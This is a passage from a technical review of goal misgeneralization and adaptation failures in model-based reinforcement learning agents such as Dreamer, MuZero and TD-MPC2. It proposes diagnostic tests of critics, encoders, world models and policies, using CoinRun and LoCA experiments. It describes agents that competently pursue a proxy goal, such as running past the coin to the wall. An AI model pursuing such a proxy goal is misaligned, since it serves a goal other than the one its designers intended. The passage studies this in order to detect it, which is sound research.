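The predicted reward for the first target falls below 2, the value of the second target, only when $p$ is less than a third. In a later experiment with DreamerV2 and a large buffer, the prediction for the first target was about 2.5, as an even mixture would give. A planner that uses this prediction will keep choosing the first target. Emptying the buffer removes the outdated samples, but it also removes every sample of the second target. This can lead to catastrophic forgetting: a neural network uses the same weights for every place, so training on one place alone gradually overwrites what it had learned about the others.

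Finding a buffer size that avoids both problems is hard. In a grid world with only 256 states, agents with very large buffers came close to the best return for a while in the second phase. By then, new samples of the first target far outnumbered old ones, and the buffer still held some samples of the second target. As the samples of the second target dropped out, performance fell again.

### Four ways to fail

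Experiments with simpler agents revealed two more causes. Wan and colleagues compared three planners in a grid world that learned task A about equally fast. Only one adapted, and the other two differed from it in a single design choice each. Together with the buffer problems, this gives four failure modes:

| Failure mode | Where it appeared | Part it implicates |
|---|---|---|
| The planner relies on values that change only in states the agent currently visits | a grid-world planner; probably MuZero | critic |
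| The model's predictions assume that the agent still follows its old policy | a grid-world planner that predicted two steps at once | dynamics model and reward predictor |
| Outdated samples in a large buffer distort the predictions | PlaNet and DreamerV2 | reward predictor |
| With a small buffer, the network forgets places it no longer sees | PlaNet and DreamerV2 | reward predictor, possibly the rest of the world model |

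MuZero's design gives reason to suspect its critic. The critic learns from search values that the agent stores in the buffer when it visits a state and does not update afterwards. The values for states outside the zone therefore stay the same throughout the second phase, even though the reward has changed. Wan and colleagues believe this explains part of MuZero's regret, but they did not test it by swapping the critic.

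A prediction over several steps depends on the policy because the agent's later actions affect where it ends up. After training on task A, a two-step model has learned what happens when the agent takes one action and then continues toward the first target. In an experiment by van Seijen and colleagues, switching from one-step to two-step predictions raised regret from about 1,700 to 24,900 steps.

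Judged by behavior alone, an agent with a low return in this test can seem either to have a wrong goal or to have lost its skill. In the grid world, Sarsa kept going to the first target and collected a reward of 1 each time, which might suggest a wrong goal. The two planners that failed to adapt mostly moved back and forth and usually collected nothing, which might suggest lost skill. Sarsa therefore scored higher, although it had adapted no better.

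Agents that generalize between states can pass the test. Wan and colleagues also built an agent from simple linear functions, in which each sample affects few other predictions, and it came close to the best return in the second phase. When they replaced the linear functions with neural networks, the agent failed, and its reward map showed the same forgetting.

### Fixing the buffer and splitting the predictor

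Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, found a way to remove only the outdated samples. When a new sample arrives and the buffer already holds enough samples from nearby states, their method deletes the oldest of those. It measures nearness with a separate network, which learns from random movement to give similar codes to states one action apart. Samples from distant states stay in the buffer however old they are.

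PlaNet and DreamerV2 train on whole sequences, so deleting single samples would leave gaps. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues therefore kept the sequences and erased only the outdated rewards. The images and actions could still train the dynamics model, but the reward predictor no longer learned from the old rewards. Both agents then came close to the best return in the arm task. DreamerV2's map showed about 1 at the first target, and the agent no longer forgot the second.

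This is good evidence that the reward predictor was at fault, but the test was not quite a component swap, because the method also changed how often training started from each part of the space. In the grid world, an ordinary buffer of the same size as the new one (about 25,600 samples) failed, so the benefit came from which samples the new buffer kept. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues tested only changes in reward, in tasks that were easy to explore. In the arm task, a target was about 25 actions away, and they warn that longer tasks may also need a better planning method.

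*Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) divides the reward predictor into separate network outputs, one for each group of states. The agent groups states by the rewards it has found there. In the experiments it always found three groups, namely the two targets and everything else. When a reward in one group doesn't fit what the agent has seen before, the agent discards the group's old samples and retrains the output for that group, keeping the encoder, the dynamics model and the other reward outputs frozen.

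PlaNet and Dreamer adapted faster with this method than with local forgetting, and the method needed about as much memory and time as the ordinary agents. The advantage remained when Alver and colleagues added random noise to the rewards and made the zone slippery after the change. Because the encoder and dynamics model were frozen, the agents must have recovered through the new reward predictions and the behavior derived from them, which means the frozen parts were good enough for the new task.

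### Newer agents

A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no LoCA tests of DreamerV3, Dreamer 4 or TD-MPC2, but several studies are closely related. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) reports tests of a trained DreamerV3 in simulations that suddenly changed. After a local change in a task where an arm brings a ball to a target, the error in predicted observations more than doubled and the error in predicted rewards rose steeply.

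Monitoring reward errors in this way would reliably catch only one of two possible mistakes in CoinRun. An agent that ran to a bare wall would get 0 instead of the predicted 10, which would make the error obvious. But if its predictor also failed to value coins in the middle of the level, the agent would rarely touch one, so that mistake would seldom show up.

*Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) studies how agents adapt to changes in physics. An agent needed around 40,000 steps to adapt from a simulated car to a real one and 10,000 to adapt to a single change in the real car's dynamics. The paper leaves changes in the reward to future work.

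Agents that revise a world model without this kind of replay buffer face a similar dilemma. *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) compared language-model agents that kept revising one world model through a series of changing worlds with agents that started afresh in each. With the language model Gemma, revising scored higher in the third world (94.3 against 70.5) but lower in the fourth (79.9 against 90.2), where the revised model retained a rule that no longer existed and kept predicting its effects.

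Emptying a buffer at the right moment also depends on someone telling the agent when the task has changed. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, count such signals as privileged information that a continually learning agent should do without. Neither local forgetting nor partial models need these signals.

### An outdated goal

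A LoCA agent that keeps heading for the old target behaves much like the CoinRun agent that runs to the wall. Both are skillful, both pass up a better reward, and an observer could easily describe what each is pursuing. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) distinguishes "virtual drift", in which the agent meets new observations under the same reward rule, from "real drift", in which the rule itself changes. Moving the coin in CoinRun is virtual drift, because a coin is worth 10 before and after. LoCA is real drift, because the rewards themselves change. The LoCA agent learned the old reward correctly and failed to update it, whereas in goal misgeneralization the agent picks the wrong one of several cues that fit a constant reward.

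One way to tell the two apart is to check whether a single reward function could fit both the old and the new data. In LoCA, none can, because the same position of the arm gives a reward of 4 in one sample and 1 in another, so the old samples have to be deleted. In CoinRun, the rule that touching a coin earns a reward of 10 fits every level, old and new. If an agent kept learning after the coin had moved, its old samples would still be correct, and deleting them would not help.

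For the same reason, the fixes for LoCA would not prevent goal misgeneralization. Local forgetting removes outdated rewards, and partial models react to surprising ones. As long as the coin is always at the wall, no reward is outdated or surprising.

The useful part of LoCA here is its method, especially the reward map. The arm task would need only a small change to test for a wrong goal. The rewarded target would have a fixed color and always be in the same corner during training, then move to the opposite corner with its reward unchanged. If the map's bright spot stayed in the old corner, that would show that the reward predictor had learned the location instead of the target.

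## Testing the dynamics model and the encoder

An agent can value coins correctly and still run to a bare wall. As the first section described, its dynamics model may predict a coin at the wall when there is none, or its encoder may miss a coin in the middle of the level. The encoder may also represent a bare wall as a wall with a coin.

All of these agents appear to pursue the wall, but they should behave differently when a coin is close. With $\gamma = 0.999$, a coin five steps away has a discounted value of 9.95, and an imagined coin at a wall 200 steps away has a discounted value of 8.19. A planner whose only fault is imagining the coin at the wall should therefore take the real one. If the agent runs past a coin in plain view, the dynamics model is unlikely to be the cause, unless it also fails to predict contact with coins mid-level.

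A dynamics model that wrongly predicts a coin at the wall largely doesn't affect standard Dreamer, which imagines trajectories only during training, when every level has a coin there. The same fault can affect MuZero and TD-MPC2, which plan while they act, or a Dreamer agent that keeps training after the coin has moved. An encoder fault can affect any of these agents.

### Models that only have to get the values right

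Some world models have little reason to represent the coin at all. For a model $m$ that predicts rewards $r_m$ and next states $s'$, the Bellman operator takes any estimate $v$ of the values and updates it by looking one step ahead:

$$(\mathcal{T}^{m}_{\pi}v)(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi,\; s'\sim m}\left[r_m(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\right]$$

Two models are value-equivalent if they give the same result for every policy $\pi$ and every estimate $v$ in some chosen set. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) also describes a version for unlimited look-ahead, in which the model only has to give the true value of each policy in the set. More models qualify when the set is smaller.

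MuZero is the best-known agent built on this idea, and its training never compares a predicted state with the real one. As *VPFlow* (2026) describes it, a predicted state can be wrong in any respect as long as it lies on the correct level set, which is the set of states with the same value as the real one.

On CoinRun's training levels, the coin's position can be inferred from the wall, so recording the coin separately would not reduce MuZero's training error. The network may still retain some information about the coin by chance, but training doesn't preserve it.

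An encoder trained to reconstruct images, as Dreamer's is, may still fail to represent the coin separately. A coin of 5 by 5 pixels covers only 0.6 percent of a 64 by 64 image, so leaving it out adds little to the average error. The decoder could also learn to draw a coin wherever the code indicates the right-hand wall. It would then reproduce every training image correctly, even though the code contained no separate information about the coin.

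*Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) proves that, for models that predict several possible futures, losses like MuZero's are uncalibrated when computed from samples. Minimizing them need not produce the correct model or values. The proof applies to stochastic variants of MuZero, since the original predicts only a single future.

### Comparing imagined and real outcomes

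The most direct test of a dynamics model is to let it predict what will happen and then compare the prediction with what does happen. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* gives a procedure for DreamerV3. At each step, the agent's actor and world model together imagine the next 16 steps, and the decoder turns each imagined state into a predicted observation $\hat{x}$. Once the real steps have passed, the error is

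$$e_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\left|\hat{x}_{t+i} - x_{t+i}\right|$$

With images, the difference is an image that shows where the prediction went wrong. In a lunar landing game, an unexpected push carried the spacecraft into a region it had rarely visited in training, and the spacecraft disappeared from the predicted images. The method also worked on a real quadcopter, where hitting it with a broomstick produced a clear peak in the error.

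The paper stresses that such an error shows that something is abnormal but not what it means. Some changes were also indistinguishable from noise in the average error, though they often showed up in single variables. An imagined coin would be easy to miss in the same way because it affects few pixels. In CoinRun, the experimenter should therefore look only at the area beside the wall and record whether a coin appears there.

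The experimenter should also start with a bare wall already in view and feed the model the actions that lead to it. If the wall were still out of view, predicting a coin there would be reasonable, because every training level had one. With the wall in view, a coin in the imagined images contradicts what the agent can see. In a second run, the experimenter should move the character toward a coin in the middle of the level to check that the model predicts the contact.

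A wrong picture may come from the encoder rather than the dynamics model, because the encoder may have encoded the first image incorrectly. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, separate the two by checking the reconstruction before the model predicts anything. They trained a world model similar to Dreamer 4 on 200 simulated control tasks. When it encoded and reconstructed a maze it had never seen, the agent and the goal could be in the right places while the walls came from a different maze in the training data. An encoder that adds a coin to a bare wall would be making the same kind of mistake.

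The redrawn images scored 17.3 decibels on a standard measure of fidelity for ten unfamiliar tasks, compared with 38.3 for familiar ones, which means their squared error was roughly 120 times as large. Hansen and Wang then retrained parts of the model on 50 episodes of random movement per task. When they retrained only the dynamics model, its predicted videos still scored 11.3 decibels lower than a video that repeated the last frame. When they also retrained the encoder and decoder, the predicted videos scored 2.7 decibels higher than the repeated frame.

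This points to the encoder and decoder, though the result is partly built in, because a predicted video can't look better than the images the decoder can produce. The failure is one of skill, since the model had too little experience of the new tasks. Hansen and Wang found that its errors were concentrated in situations with little training data.

Average prediction error is also a poor guide to what a planner will do. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026) tested planners on Push-T, in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target position. For the two world models it examined, the prediction errors of successful and failed plans largely overlapped. Like errors in the critic, prediction errors matter only if they change the ranking of the plans.

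In another of their tests, changing only the background color cut the success rate of both models from 50.8 to 6 percent. The experimenters gave the planner its goal as an image, so the model had no learned goal that could be wrong. Since only the appearance had changed, the encoder is the likely source of this loss of skill.

### Models that ignore the action

A dynamics model can learn what the agent usually does instead of what its actions cause. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, explain how this happens. If a policy $\pi$ collected all the training data, the average transition from a state is

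$$T^{\pi}(s' \mid s) = \int T(s' \mid s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s)\,da$$

When the policy almost always takes the same action in a given situation, a dynamics model can fit the data while ignoring the action. In Push-T, for example, experts far from the block nearly always move toward it, so a model trained on their behavior may predict an approach to the block whatever action it is given.

To measure this, Nam and colleagues held the state fixed, replaced the recorded action $a$ with others from a fixed set $A$, and averaged the change in the model's prediction $\phi$:

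$$S(s) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a' \in A}\left\lVert \phi(s,a) - \phi(s,a')\right\rVert$$

In four environments, the predictions were less sensitive to the action in regions where the experts' goal strongly constrained their behavior. Low sensitivity doesn't prove that a prediction is wrong, since some actions do make little difference. In a related test, Hansen and Wang shuffle the actions among examples and measure how much the prediction error grows.

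This fault could look like a wrong goal in CoinRun. Suppose that MuZero ran right throughout training and its model now predicts progress to the right for every action. All plans then get about the same score, so the agent runs right because its policy prior favors that direction, and the planner can't use the model to find out what turning back would achieve. To check for this, the experimenter can have the model predict the results of moving left and moving right from the same state, then compare both predictions with what happens in the game.

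Nam and colleagues also tested whether models can handle new combinations of familiar states and actions, using a benchmark with eight variants of four standard tasks. In Avoid-T, for example, the agent has to move around the block it pushed in training. Each position and action is familiar on its own, but many of the combinations are rare in the training data. The world models they tested, which did not include Dreamer, MuZero or TD-MPC2, often failed on such variants.

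To find out which part was responsible, they trained other predictors on the true positions of the objects instead of images. This amounts to replacing the encoder with a perfect one. The results depended on whether the agent had to touch anything:

| Kind of task | Planning with true positions | Likely source of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Moving through free space | as good as on the original task, or better | encoder, where the image-based model fails |
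| Pushing or inserting objects | worse than on the original task | dynamics model, possibly the encoder as well |

In the tasks with contact, prediction errors often grew by a factor of 10 to 1,000, even with true positions. These are failures of skill because, as in the tests by Maes and colleagues, the experimenters supplied the new goal and the planner tried to reach it using bad predictions.

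The results from TwoRoom are harder to classify. In this environment, an agent moves between two rooms through a narrow passage, and only its position changes, so the new routes produced familiar images. Predictions became more accurate on these routes, yet planning got worse for the image-based models and stayed stable for models given the true positions. Nam and colleagues suspect that the learned codes distort differences between positions that matter for planning. The planner measures progress by comparing these codes, so if the encoder gives two distant places similar codes, the agent could navigate competently to the wrong one, which would look much like pursuing a wrong goal. Recording where the failed runs ended would show whether this happened.

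### What the encoder keeps

A simple test of an encoder is to show it pairs of images that differ only in the coin. If the two codes are identical, the encoder has discarded the information about the coin. If they differ, the difference might still be too small or irregular for the rest of the agent to use, so the experimenter should also train a probe, a small network that learns to read the coin's position from the code while the encoder stays fixed.

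The probe needs training levels with coins in random places. On the agent's own training levels, it could score well by locating the wall instead of the coin. Its accuracy on new levels should then be compared with that of a probe that reads the image directly, which shows how well the task can be done, and a probe that reads the output of an untrained encoder, which shows how much information about the coin's position is preserved without training. Success shows only that the information is available, and the critic or the policy may still not use it.

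Applying the same probe to imagined states tests the dynamics model. If the probe finds the coin in the current state but not five imagined steps later, when the coin should still be in view, the dynamics model has lost information about the coin that the encoder captured.

Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, did something similar with MuZero in two ProcGen games. They trained a decoder to redraw the screen from MuZero's internal state without letting the decoder influence the agent. In Chaser, the state held precise information about the character's position at the current step but not five steps ahead. When they trained the agent itself to reconstruct images, its predictions kept the character's position over several steps. A value-equivalent model can therefore lose even a feature that matters for the game.

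They also measured how such extra training affects scores across all 16 ProcGen games. The agents trained on 500 levels per game and then played unseen levels. A score of 0 is the lowest possible and 1 the highest:

| Agent | Average score on unseen levels |
|---|---|
| Q-learning, without a model | 0.36 |
| Q-learning, with a model used only in training | 0.45 |
| MuZero | 0.50 |
| MuZero, also reconstructing images | 0.57 |
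| MuZero, also telling real future frames from unrelated ones | 0.63 |
| MuZero, also predicting its own future internal states | 0.64 |

The last three agents use self-supervised losses, which are computed from the observations instead of the reward. These losses helped very little with 10 training levels, but a great deal with 100 or more. Anand and colleagues also found that, among agents that did equally well in training, those with self-supervised losses generalized better.

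These were the best scores on ProcGen in 2021, but the gain in skill doesn't show which goal the agents learned, because the coin is always at the far right in the standard CoinRun levels. A self-supervised loss could make the encoder keep information about the coin, but it carries no information about whether the coin earns the reward. When Anand and colleagues changed the reward function instead, in the Meta-World robot arm tasks, reconstructing images gave no clear benefit. With reconstruction, success on new tasks went from 26.5 to 25.0 percent after training on 10 tasks, and from 17.7 to 18.5 percent after training on 45.

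Newer self-supervised models are still fragile. The two models that failed when Maes and colleagues changed the background color both learn by predicting their own future states, as do some of the models that failed in AnyGoal. One of the AnyGoal models also learns to infer which action led from one image to the next, which encourages its encoder to keep information about whatever the agent can control. That objective might do little to make the encoder keep information about a coin, which stays where it is until the character touches it.

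### Planning with the exact dynamics

The third test replaces the learned dynamics model with the game itself. For each action the planner considers, a copy of the game runs the action and draws the resulting screen. The agent's own encoder turns that screen into an internal state, which the reward predictor, critic and policy prior take as input as usual. The test therefore changes only the predictions of what each action does. Hamrick and colleagues also gave MuZero an exact simulator, to study its planner.

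Together, the tests can distinguish the three faults described at the start of this section. The table assumes that each fault occurs alone in an agent that plans while it acts:

| Test | Dynamics model imagines a coin at the wall | Encoder drops coins in the middle | Encoder adds a coin at the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin five steps away, wall far off | agent takes it | agent runs past | agent takes it |
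| Probe on the current state, coin in the middle | finds the coin | finds nothing | finds the coin |
| Probe on the current state, bare wall | finds nothing | finds nothing | finds a coin |
| Planning with the exact dynamics | corrects the behavior | no change | no change |

He and colleagues used exact dynamics to find out how good MuZero's learned model is. They trained 30 agents each in Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, and in a deterministic Lunar Lander, and 20 agents in the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the reward that the model predicted for a sequence of $h$ actions with the reward the sequence really earned:

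$$\left|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} - \sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k u_{t+k}\right|$$

where $r$ is the real reward and $u$ the predicted one. The errors were close to zero over very short sequences and grew with length, even for the agent's own behavior. He and colleagues therefore conclude that training for value equivalence does not produce a model that is fully value-equivalent.

They also tried every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other two environments. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models were also bad at evaluating the better policies that the same agent learned later. This was less evident in Breakout, possibly because the sequences were too short for the policies to earn different rewards.

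Next, He and colleagues ran the tree search without the critic, estimating values by playing random moves inside the model. They tested this search with MuZero's policy prior and with a uniform prior, which favors no action. With the uniform prior, the search worked to some degree in Cart Pole but failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout.

In Cart Pole, search with a uniform prior performed far better with the exact dynamics than with the learned model. In Lunar Lander too, removing the prior reduced performance less with the exact dynamics. Breakout did not show this difference, so the failure there is weaker evidence against the learned model. The comparison also replaced predicted rewards with real ones, and a search with the exact game and a uniform prior needs no encoder. The gap in performance therefore measures the error of the whole world model, not just the dynamics.

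The policy prior partly hides this weakness by steering the search toward actions the agent often takes, for which the model is more accurate. He et al. confirmed this in Cart Pole, where prediction errors during the search were smaller with the prior than without it.

These tests used MuZero's training environments and involved no proxy goal, so its failures were failures of skill. They still matter for CoinRun because an agent that has always run right has little experience of turning back, and its model would be least reliable for plans that return to a coin it has passed. The prior would also steer the planner away from those plans. MuZero might therefore keep running right even if its critic valued coins.

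### A change in the rules

*TAPE* (Pan, 2026) varies only the dynamics. The agent sees a row of 32 cells, each 0 or 1, and flips one cell per step. A hidden rule then updates every cell based on its own value and those of its two neighbors. The goal is to turn all the cells to 0 within 32 steps. Pan trained the agents on one set of rules, with the rule changing from episode to episode, and tested them on other rules.

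An agent modeled on DreamerV3 reached the goal in 6.2 percent of episodes with the training rules and in 3.6 percent with new ones. A planner that knew the true rule reached it in 18.7 percent. The one-step prediction error of the agent's world model rose from 0.12 to 0.15 under new rules, and the error was about four times as large by 16 steps.

The agent's loss of the other 15 percentage points can't be attributed to a faulty dynamics model alone. Pan did not put the true rules into the Dreamer agent. The comparison planner tries 512 random action sequences at every step, whereas standard Dreamer doesn't plan when it acts, so the two differ in much more than their dynamics. Agents without a world model also did worse, with PPO falling from 7.0 to 4.2 percent and the value-learning method DQN from 7.3 to 4.8 percent.

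The reference figure of 18.7 percent is also uncertain for the new rules. In a separate check with one episode for each of the 30 test rules, the planner succeeded twice, and never on the 22 rules that produce chaotic patterns. Two successes in 30 are compatible with a true rate from about 1 to 22 percent.

The agents most likely lost skill rather than pursued a wrong goal. The goal was the same under every rule, and training offered no obvious proxy for it. An agent with a wrong goal would repeatedly steer the cells toward some other pattern, which would be visible in the final patterns. Pan's average distances from the goal can't show which happened, because they are higher than the reported success rates allow. According to those rates, 11.2 percent of the Dreamer agent's episodes under the training rules ended with at most a tenth of the cells wrong. The average could therefore be at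 most about 0.89, but the reported average is 0.938.

A planner that inferred the hidden rule from its observations did much better, with 27.3 percent on the training rules and 20.2 percent on the new ones. Knowing the dynamics clearly helps in this task, but the experiment doesn't show how much it would help Dreamer.

### Imagined targets that cannot be reached

Some planners choose an intermediate state to aim for before they choose their actions. A generator proposes possible targets, and the planner picks the one that seems to lead to the most reward. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025) examines what happens when the generator proposes a state the agent can't reach. It extends *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024).

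In Zhao's test game, the agent crosses a grid with deadly lava to collect a sword and a shield and then defeat a monster. Meeting the monster without both items ends the episode. The agent can't put an item down, so once it has the sword, it can't reach any state without the sword. About 5 percent of the generator's targets were unreachable in this way, and about 3 percent were states that can't exist in the game at all. A planner that treats these targets as reachable may choose a route to the monster that passes through an impossible state.

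Zhao's remedy is an additional network that estimates how many steps the agent needs to reach a target $g$. It learns from the rule

$$D(s,g) \leftarrow 1 + D(s',g)$$

where $D(s',g)$ is zero if the next state $s'$ fulfills the target and infinite if the episode ends there without fulfilling it. For a target the agent can never reach, the estimate keeps growing and the planner rejects it. The network has to train on the generator's proposals as well as on states the agent has visited, because an impossible state never appears in real experience. In 20 training runs, a planner called Skipper pursued far fewer impossible targets with this check, and it did better on new levels.

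Zhao relates the work to goal misgeneralization but did not design it around that concept. According to Zhao, a generator that proposes fewer impossible states and a check that rejects them both directly reduce goal misgeneralization. Better estimates of which states are reachable also reduce capability failures, because judging a target requires knowing what the agent can do. Zhao treats goal misgeneralization as one form of what the thesis calls delusional planning.

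This uses "goal" more broadly than the definitions in the first section. Skipper's final goal was still to defeat the monster, and it chose an impossible target because that seemed to be a step on the way. It misjudged what it could reach, which is a failure of skill even if the agent heads confidently for the wrong place. An experimenter could check this by changing the game so that the agent can reach the target. If the agent then continues to the monster, it had the right goal all along. If it stays at the target, it may have acquired a wrong one.

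The imagined coin at the wall is an unreachable target of this kind. But Zhao's check would probably not reject it, because in every training level the agent could reach a coin at the wall. The network would first need training on levels with no coin at the wall.

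## Testing the policy and the planner

Even if the critic and the world model favor the coin, the agent may not pursue it, because the policy may have learned a different goal. The policy's goal determines behavior in PPO and standard Dreamer, but only influences the planner in MuZero and TD-MPC2. An experimenter can test the policy by working out which action the critic and world model favor in a given state and checking whether the agent takes it.

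### A wall that the character can pass through

Langosco and colleagues made such a comparison in CoinRun by letting the character walk through the wall at the end of the level. Their critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there. If the policy pursued what the critic valued, the agent should have stopped at the wall or turned back after passing it.

The agent went through the wall all 114 times it got there. In a typical episode, the critic's value peaked around step 35, when the character was just left of the wall, but the agent kept moving right. The critic had learned to value being at the wall, while the policy had learned to move right. These goals coincided on the training levels because the wall stopped the character and the coin ended the level. Langosco and colleagues call the policy's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy" because moving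 right stands in for reaching the wall, which stands in for reaching the coin.

A critic estimates future reward, and in training the character got the reward at this point by continuing to the right, so the peak at the wall doesn't mean that the critic assigned a high value to stopping there. The space beyond the wall was also absent from both networks' training. Still, the agent left the highest-valued states and never came back, so its behavior did not follow the critic's ranking.

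### Why a correct critic would not be enough

Langosco and colleagues conclude that such a mismatch could cause goal misgeneralization even if the critic had learned the true values. PPO's update rule suggests why. Suppose one critic assigns value to coins, another assigns value to walls, and both fit the training levels perfectly. They then give the same value to every state the agent visits in training, so the advantages are the same and PPO makes the same changes to the policy with either critic.

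With two exceptions, swapping in a correct critic can change the policy only if training includes states where the two critics disagree, such as those with a coin in the middle of a level. The same should hold for Dreamer as long as its imagined levels resemble the real training levels. The first exception is early in training, when the learned critic is still inaccurate, so a correct one would give different advantages. The second is when the policy and the critic share an encoder, because a different critic could then change the features that the policy receives.

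### What each part needs to know about a level

Raileanu and Fergus (2021) argue in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that estimating a state's value takes more information than choosing an action, so a policy and a critic may come to rely on different features. Their example is Ninja, another ProcGen game, in which the goal is always to the right and reaching it earns 10. Two levels start with the same arrangement of platforms and bombs but have different backgrounds, and the best action in both is to go right. A trained PPO agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50, so with $\gamma = 0.999$ the correct starting values are 9.76 and 9.51. The first image doesn't show how long the level is, so the critic can get both values right only by recognizing the level, for example by its background, which the policy doesn't need.

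*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) gives a starker example. An agent inspects parts on an assembly line, and the episode ends early if it accepts a defective one. The policy needs only information about whether the current part is defective, while the critic needs the number of parts left. An agent with only the critic's information could not tell good parts from bad ones, so its best option would be to reject every part.

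They then trained PPO agents on ProcGen and measured what their encoders retained, using mutual information:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

This is zero if knowing $X$ is no help in predicting $Y$. The table shows how the information changed when the policy and the critic each had an encoder of their own instead of sharing one:

| Information about | Policy's encoder | Critic's encoder |
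|---|---|---|
| which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| the return still to come | +37% | +41% |
| the action taken between two successive observations | +23% | −48% |
| whether two observations are successive | −96% | +324% |

The 37 percent gain is surprising because nothing trained the policy's encoder to predict returns. Garcin and colleagues found that the encoder extracted about the same share of the available information as before, but that the observations contained more information. They conclude that the critic had biased the policy toward collecting experience useful for predicting value. A critic can therefore influence what the policy learns even when the two share no layers.

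The explanation based on recognizing levels fits CoinRun poorly, because Langosco and colleagues trained their agents on 100,000 levels. Raileanu and Fergus found that in Ninja, the value estimates of an agent trained on 200 levels rose almost linearly during an episode, as if it had memorized the level's length. An agent trained on 10,000 levels did not show this pattern.

A bound by Garcin and colleagues also suggests that memorized levels matter little here. On new levels of the same kind, an agent's average return can fall short of its return on the training levels by at most

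$$\sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\; I(Z;L)}$$

where $|L|$ is the number of training levels, $Z$ is the output of the policy's encoder and $D$ is twice the largest possible return. For 100,000 levels and a largest return of 10, the shortfall is at most about 0.3, even if the encoder's output identifies every level exactly. The bound does not cover levels with the coin in a new place, which are of a different kind. An agent can therefore do well on any number of new levels with the coin at the wall and still have the wrong goal.

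The explanation fits better without memorization. The critic's estimate has to reflect how near the reward is, and the wall indicates that. The policy doesn't need to depend on the wall, because moving right is best whether or not the wall is in view. In Langosco and colleagues' agents, the policy and the critic shared an encoder but also had separate layers, which could weight the wall differently.

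The passable-wall experiment cannot confirm this explanation. A policy that did respond to the wall might also have walked through it, since it had never learned to stop there. Erasing the wall from images taken near the end of ordinary levels would be a more direct test. If the explanation is right, the critic's value should drop sharply while the policy's action probabilities hardly change.

### Measuring the disagreement

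Policy and critic can also contradict each other in agents that plan. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, studied AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, which searches using the exact rules of a game. Its training penalizes errors in the policy and in the value, but not contradictions between them. In Tic-Tac-Toe, where every legal position can be checked, AlphaZero learned to play optimally, but in some positions its policy chose a winning move while its value output predicted a loss. The value errors, which could not be detected from the agent's play alone, were largest in positions that it had rarely or never visited in training.

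To measure the disagreement, Grupen and colleagues turn the values into a second policy that looks one step ahead:

$$\pi_v(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{v(s'_a)}}{\sum_b e^{v(s'_b)}}$$

Here $s'_a$ is the state that follows action $a$. They then compute the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{KL}(\pi_p \,\|\, \pi_v)$, which is zero when the agent's usual policy $\pi_p$ matches $\pi_v$ and grows as the two become more different.

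This measure would need adjusting for CoinRun. One step toward the coin raises the correct value by only about 0.01, so $\pi_v$ would be nearly uniform over the actions. According to Raileanu and Fergus, ProcGen games, including this version of CoinRun, have 15 actions. A policy that always takes the same action would therefore score about $\ln 15 \approx 2.71$, whether it moved toward the coin or away from it. It would be better to look several steps ahead in a copy of the game and count how often the policy takes the action that leads to the highest value.

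Grupen and colleagues also reduced the disagreement by up to 76 percent. Their method sometimes chooses training moves by value alone, and it adds rotated or mirrored positions where the value estimates are least consistent. But if the policy and the critic both favor the wall, the measured disagreement may be low.

### One set of weights, three ways of acting

An experimenter can separate the policy's goal from the planner's in an agent that plans by running the same trained weights in three ways. In the first run, the policy acts alone. In the second, the planner uses the policy prior as usual, and in the third it uses a uniform prior, which gives every action the same probability. The experimenter runs the same crossed test each time and records whether the agent takes the coin, goes to the wall or does neither.

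| Policy alone | Planner with its prior | Planner with a uniform prior | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| wall | coin | coin | the policy has the wrong goal and the planner corrects it |
| wall | wall | coin | the prior keeps the planner away from the coin |
| wall | wall | wall | the fault is at least partly in the critic, the world model or both |
| coin | wall | wall | the policy is sound, but the planner's scores favor the wall |
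| wall or coin | wall or coin | neither | unguided planning has lost its skill, so the third run is uninformative |

For TD-MPC2, the third run would leave out the action sequences that the policy prior generates. The prior would still have some influence, because TD-MPC2 also uses it to choose the last action when the critic scores a plan.

*Dream-MPC* contains a similar three-way comparison, but it measures scores instead of goals. It uses agents trained with BMPC, the variant of TD-MPC2 whose policy imitates its planner. The guided planner starts from five action sequences from the policy and improves each once. The unguided planner starts from 512 random sequences and improves each five times.

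| Task | Policy alone | Planner with policy prior | Planner without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a two-jointed pendulum | 564 | 596 | 554 |
| Humanoid running | 458 | 531 | 7 |
| Humanoid reaching for a point | 2,117 | 4,348 | 842 |
| Robot arm pressing a button (success rate) | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

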